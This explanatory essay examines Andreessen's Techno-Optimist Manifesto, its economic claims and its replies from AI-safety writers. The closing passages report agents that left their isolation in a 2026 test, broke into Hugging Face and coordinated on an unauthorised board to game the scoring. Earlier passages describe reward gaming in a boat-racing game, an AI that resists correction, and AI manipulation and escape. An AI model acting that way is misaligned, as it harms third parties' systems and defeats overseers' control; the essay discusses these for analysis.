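Andreessen takes Nordhaus's 2% figure as proof that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper by Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change. Nordhaus estimated that from 1948 to 2001, American businesses outside farming kept 2.2% of the gain from higher productivity as profit above the normal return on their capital.

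He thought that innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings from their inventions, and that competition then reduces this extra profit by about a fifth each year. Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 a year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After ten years, the innovator has kept about $31 of the $1,000 saved, and this share keeps shrinking because the savings continue while the extra profit disappears.

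Andreessen reports the number accurately but concludes too much from it. Nordhaus measured value by the fall in the cost of production and did not subtract harm to third parties. By this measure, a machine that rolls cigarettes more cheaply benefits society, regardless of how much lung cancer the cigarettes cause. Nordhaus knew how large such harms can be. In 2011, he, Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused damage worth more than the value those stations added to the economy.

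The 98% also goes to consumers as a group. Nordhaus did not ask which consumers gained or what happened to workers whose skills lost their value, so his estimate can't be used to rebut critics who complained about distribution. The 2% excludes engineers' salaries and investors' ordinary returns, so it covers less than "creators" suggests. It is an average over half a century that ended before Google and Facebook became very large, and a company with a strong patent or a network that users can't easily leave may keep far more.

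Smith draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact. If inventors keep so little of the value they create, people have too little reason to invent, and a free market will produce less new technology than would be best for society. That is an argument for public research money, tax credits and patents. It also explains why Smith expects researchers to have so much left to find.

### Does comparative advantage guarantee jobs?

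Andreessen's second big economic claim is that comparative advantage, in a properly free market, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The economist David Ricardo worked out the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It also applies to a person and a machine. Imagine an AI system and a human worker who can each write reports or lesson plans:

| | Reports per hour | Lesson plans per hour | Reports given up for each plan |
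|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Worker | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for each lesson plan it writes, while the worker gives up only half a report. The worker therefore has the comparative advantage in lesson plans. If they trade at three reports per plan, the worker can spend an hour writing two plans and swap them for six reports, instead of writing one report alone. The AI's owner gets two plans for six reports instead of giving up ten to make them. Both are better off, as Ricardo showed, which most people find surprising.

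The most the worker can charge depends on the price of the AI's time. The AI can write two lesson plans in six minutes. If it rents for $300 an hour, those six minutes cost $30, so the worker can charge up to $30 for the hour it takes to write the same two plans. If more data centres open and the rent falls to $10 an hour, the worker can charge at most $1. The worker still has the comparative advantage in lesson plans, because nothing in the table has changed, but no longer earns a living from it.

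Ricardo's reasoning shows that trade brings gains, but it doesn't show that the wage will be high, or even enough to live on. It doesn't guarantee employment either, because the textbook version assumes that everyone has work. Trade leaves the worker no worse off than working alone, but working alone takes land, energy and tools, which AI companies may also be bidding for.

Smith made the best argument for Andreessen's conclusion in March 2024, in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*. He argued that computing power will stay scarce and that its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks, as in the $300 case, which would leave well-paid work for people. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, modelled the longer run in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumed that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and found that wages settle at the cost of the computing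 power needed to replace a person, while labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued in January 2025 that wages could even fall below subsistence. They disagree mostly about how scarce computing power and other physical capital will remain, which Ricardo's theory does not predict.

Evidence on wages so far is mixed. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data the same year and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while pay had hardly moved. Both teams studied an early period, when AI mostly did parts of jobs, so neither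 result settles what happens if it can do nearly all of them.

Andreessen also argues that technology "drives wages up, not down" because markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, and he cites 300 years of history as proof. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, and a machine that replaces workers can lower it while raising output per head. Wages did rise enormously over those three centuries, but most of the benefit came too late for someone who started work in 1780. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain grew by 46% and real wages by only 12%.

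### What progress writers built afterwards

Andreessen told Pethokoukis that readers could take the manifesto as the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, and that Ezra Klein, one of his sharpest critics, was always "so close" to agreeing with him. Andreessen admired Klein's article complaining that Democrats load every building project with unrelated goals. Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson expanded that complaint into a book, *Abundance*, in March 2025. Like Andreessen, they want more housing, clean energy and invention, but like Smith, they want a more capable government to help produce them.

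Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, began publishing *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in instalments in the summer of 2024. Crawford (2024), in *On “techno-humanism”*, explained that he wanted the name to convey both the value of technology and its ultimate goal, human well-being. Richard Ngo had already used the word for a somewhat different idea. Crawford also contrasted effective altruists, who in his view treat progress as almost unstoppable, with progress writers, who see it as fragile and dependent on people who push it forward. The progress writers' view is the same as Smith's active optimism. Crawford finished the series in 2025 and announced that MIT Press would publish it as a book.

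## Did it attack the AI safety field, and how did people worried about AI risk answer?

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen had already attacked people who worry about AI risk. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a technology that people own and control, and calls the fear that it will decide to kill everyone a category error. He argues that AI has no drive to survive because, unlike animals, it did not evolve. He sorts people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms economists take from Prohibition, which pious people demanded and smugglers profited from. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep competitors out. He says that some of the Baptists belong to an "AI risk cult".

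Andreessen was trying to influence policy with his essay "Why AI will save the world." Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, described the essay as an attack on "doomers" and their "irrational" panic. Later that month, Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

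### How far the manifesto was aimed at AI safety

The manifesto can reasonably be read as continuing the attack Andreessen began in his June essay. He puts "existential risk" first in his list of enemies and likens slowing AI to murder. Fortune (2023) described both essays as "largely concerned with bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents". Marantz (2024) reports in *Among the AI Doomsayers* that Andreessen had also put "p(Doom) = 0" in his Twitter profile, using slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

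But seven of the twelve names on the list concern environmental, development or corporate policy, and the longest part of the manifesto is about markets. The manifesto doesn't condemn technical AI safety research. Research that makes AI systems do what people intend would make AI, which Andreessen calls a "universal problem solver", more useful, as long as it didn't delay anything.

The manifesto therefore attacks one policy, slowing AI down, and a concept used to argue for it. Support for that policy varied even among people who worried about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote an essay on whether to slow AI down. Marantz notes that after ten thousand words she concluded, "I could go either way". The June essay is a more personal attack, because in it Andreessen questions the motives of people who disagree with him.

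### Answers from people who saw risks

The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus replied to the manifesto that seeing the risks is part of being an optimist, in remarks that Jones relayed that week. He later told Marantz that he was "very skeptical" of human extinction, but that an incident which killed one or two per cent of the population, or 80 to 160 million people in a world of 8 billion, did not sound implausible. Andreessen rejects "Apocalypse" in the manifesto but does not separately consider a disaster of that size.

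Another venture capital investor had objected to the June essay on similar grounds. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* argued that Andreessen psychoanalysed his critics and barely addressed the risk itself, apart from one sentence saying that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive. An investor has much the same financial interest in AI as Andreessen, so money alone doesn't explain which side people took.

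The sentence is also a poor argument, because software can pursue an objective without being alive. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to finish the race. Instead it circled endlessly in a lagoon, collecting points while repeatedly catching fire and hitting other boats. The objective the researchers had specified didn't quite match what they wanted. AI safety researchers fear that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong objective would resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that objective.

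Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel answered his June 2023 essay. Some accounts say Patel was answering the manifesto, but his rebuttal, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", appeared in June, and the manifesto wasn't published until October. The confusion probably comes from Marantz, who describes both essays before he mentions Patel's "respectful counter-arguments" and the blocking. Andreessen was free to block Patel, but his manifesto later praised "free discourse" and quoted a line against "answers that can't be questioned".

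Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, a magazine popular with AI safety researchers, took the insults more lightly. She told Marantz that e/acc supporters seemed to regard people like her as pedantic nerds who kept them from making a profit. She said this was fair but "not necessarily an argument proving us wrong".

### The "murder" argument, step by step

Andreessen does offer an argument for speed, and it deserves an answer on its merits. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

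1. AI will prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
2. If people slow AI down, its help will come too late for some of those who would have lived.
3. Causing preventable deaths by delay is a form of murder.
4. Therefore any slowing of AI is a form of murder.

Delays do kill people. Richard Ngo, who disagrees with Andreessen about AI, gives the example of RTS,S, a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials. He attributes six of those years to precautions by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved the vaccine. But officials could use trial results to estimate how many children RTS,S would save, and nobody can make that estimate for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. A government could also slow the development of the largest general-purpose models without slowing work on a program that looks for tumours in scans.

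The premise about murder is too strong. Murder requires intent, and most people distinguish killing someone from failing to save them. Without that distinction, an investor who funds a chatbot start-up instead of malaria nets would also be a murderer.

Andreessen's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that slowing AI never prevents more deaths than it causes. A post on the blog Pixel Envy, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, made much the same objection as Meyer, using self-driving cars as its example.

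A hypothetical example shows how much the missing premise matters. Suppose that a delay causes one million deaths, and that 8 billion people are alive. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000, it saves one million lives on average, as many as it loses. Any larger reduction makes the delay worthwhile. Counting future generations would lower the threshold.

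One of accelerationists' two main answers is that the risk is zero or close to it, so a delay would reduce it little or not at all. This claim requires great confidence. In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Researchers may be poor forecasters, but the same doubt applies to "p(Doom) = 0", which is also a forecast.

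The other answer is that delay doesn't make AI safer. If American companies stop, Chinese ones may continue, and engineers may have to build powerful systems to learn how to control them. Delay could even add dangers. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the @BasedBeffJezos account, told Marantz that fear of AI might produce "an authoritarian government that is assisted by AI to oppress its people". This is the better answer, because if one chance in 8,000 can justify a million deaths, as in the illustration, anyone can defend a useless rule by asserting that it helps a little. Supporters of a delay need to explain what people would do with the extra time.

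The Stanford economist Charles Jones later put numbers on both sides of this trade-off in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value American agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk can be justified even without counting the benefit to future generations, but only if the spending works.

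The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, reached a conclusion closer to Andreessen's in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, who will all die without a major medical advance. If they have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligent AI could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching the AI would then increase their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 97%. This result depends heavily on AI curing ageing and on leaving out people not yet born. In many versions of his model, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Andreessen's opposition to "any deceleration" would rule out that pause.

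### Ngo's three cracks

Ngo agrees with Andreessen on many points. He thinks techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history, that free markets and free speech deserve much of the credit, and that most criticism of techno-optimism rests on poor history and economics. He would like to be a techno-optimist himself, but isn't because of the "cracks" that technology has opened over the last century.

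Ngo argues that technology has made war far more destructive, through machine guns, firebombing and nuclear weapons, and he thinks the world escaped nuclear war partly by luck. Technology also lets the powerful exploit the weak on a larger scale. His present-day example is factory farming, which kills about as many animals each year as the number of humans who have ever lived. He also argues that civilisation has become more vulnerable to a few reckless or malicious people, especially those able to engineer a virus.

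Ngo admits that optimists have partial replies. Wars are rarer in a richer world, and cheap cultured meat could end factory farming. If war and factory farming were the only problems, he would still expect attempts to restrain technology to do more harm than good.

Ngo's view changes when he considers AI, first as a tool and then as an agent. As a tool, AI strengthens both inventors and attackers, and he says nobody knows which effect will be larger. Later, he expects companies to give AI systems longer and more complicated tasks that require them to judge which outcomes are better. Ngo then applies the techno-optimists' own reasoning that free people tend to improve the world according to their values, and concludes that AI agents with freedom to act will tend to improve it according to theirs. He thinks the most likely outcome is good, with AIs as wise teachers and mentors. But their values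 might conflict with ours, and hundreds of millions of people could be relying on copies of the same model by the time anyone noticed.

Ngo is less fair when he says the manifesto "draws heavily" on the philosophy of Nick Land, who expects humans to lose control and welcomes it. "Nothing human makes it out of the near future", Land wrote. Andreessen borrows a phrase from Land but not that view. One of Ngo's readers suggested that Andreessen was using Land only to explain the economics, and the text supports that reading. The charge better fits the founders of e/acc, who are indifferent to whether intelligence stays biological. Grace told Marantz that safety researchers had spent years warning that AI might kill everyone, and had never expected to have to add, "we think that's a bad thing".

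Ngo makes better use of Land when he draws on him to warn that the faster people go, the less time they have to notice they are drifting away from what they value. He adds that humanity has plenty of time on a cosmic scale but no "reset button" if it loses control. Andreessen's argument about delay is strong here, because a patient who will die this year can't wait. Ngo is asking people alive now to accept the harm of delay for the sake of a much longer future.

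His alternative, techno-humanism, is more a research programme than a set of limits. He wants scientists to study how AI systems acquire their motives, test better voting systems and online institutions, and find ways to check knowledge that AIs produce. He doesn't say what should happen if AI advances faster than this research.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin shares more of Andreessen's enthusiasm than Ngo does, but in "My techno-optimism" he, too, makes an exception for AI. He regards it as a new kind of mind that could replace humans as the dominant species. He thinks some people would probably survive a nuclear war or a pandemic and rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence could hunt down the survivors, perhaps even on Mars. He also fears that AI will concentrate power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, and machines could replace them.

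His answer is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and Buterin thinks societies stay freer when protection is easy. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to remain independent. He would speed up:

- protection against disease, such as air filters, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks;
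- infrastructure that survives disasters, such as local solar power and satellite internet;
- computer security, including mathematical proofs that a program does only what it should;
- tools for judging information, such as the notes that Twitter users add to misleading posts.

Andreessen would welcome most of this, since his June essay proposed using AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. He and Buterin disagree over whether anyone should favour these technologies over others. Buterin points out that smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer all eased after people campaigned and coordinated, and he doesn't expect markets to choose the safer technologies by themselves. This view is close to Noah Smith's active optimism.

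One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, liked the plan but doubted that AI would develop in a way that fit it. The commenter argued that an AI system can learn to manipulate people by trying messages and keeping those that work. Teaching a system to protect people from manipulation is harder, because somebody must first decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate. The commenter also expected AI to lead to more centralisation. Big companies become inefficient partly because their employees have different aims and information, whereas copies of one AI could coordinate easily and take over larger parts of the economy.

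Another reader pointed out that smog and acid rain had done damage for years before anyone fixed them, but if the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI killed everyone, no one would be left to fix it. A third reader replied that this depends on how much more capable an AI becomes with extra computing power. If returns diminish steeply, an escaped system would be only somewhat more capable than the older, stable systems still under human control, and people with most of the computers and weapons could use those to defeat it. If returns don't diminish steeply, a single escape might be enough to kill everyone.

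Others on the forum objected that d/acc offered too little to people who thought some AI development had to stop. In January 2025 Buterin moved closer to their view. He proposed that governments consider building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

### The evidence of 2026

Both sides gained evidence in 2026. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system had diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases correctly, against 36%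 for general physicians with reference materials. These results make Andreessen's premise that AI can save lives more believable, although success on simulated cases doesn't show that the system has saved any. Other evidence weakened his claim that AI has no goals. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. This is the lagoon problem on a much larger scale, and it involved another company's real computers. An accelerationist can answer that engineers learn to correct such faults by seeing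 them, which is how Andreessen expects technology to improve. But the LessWrong objection about a second try concerns a system so capable that people would have no chance to correct it after its first escape.
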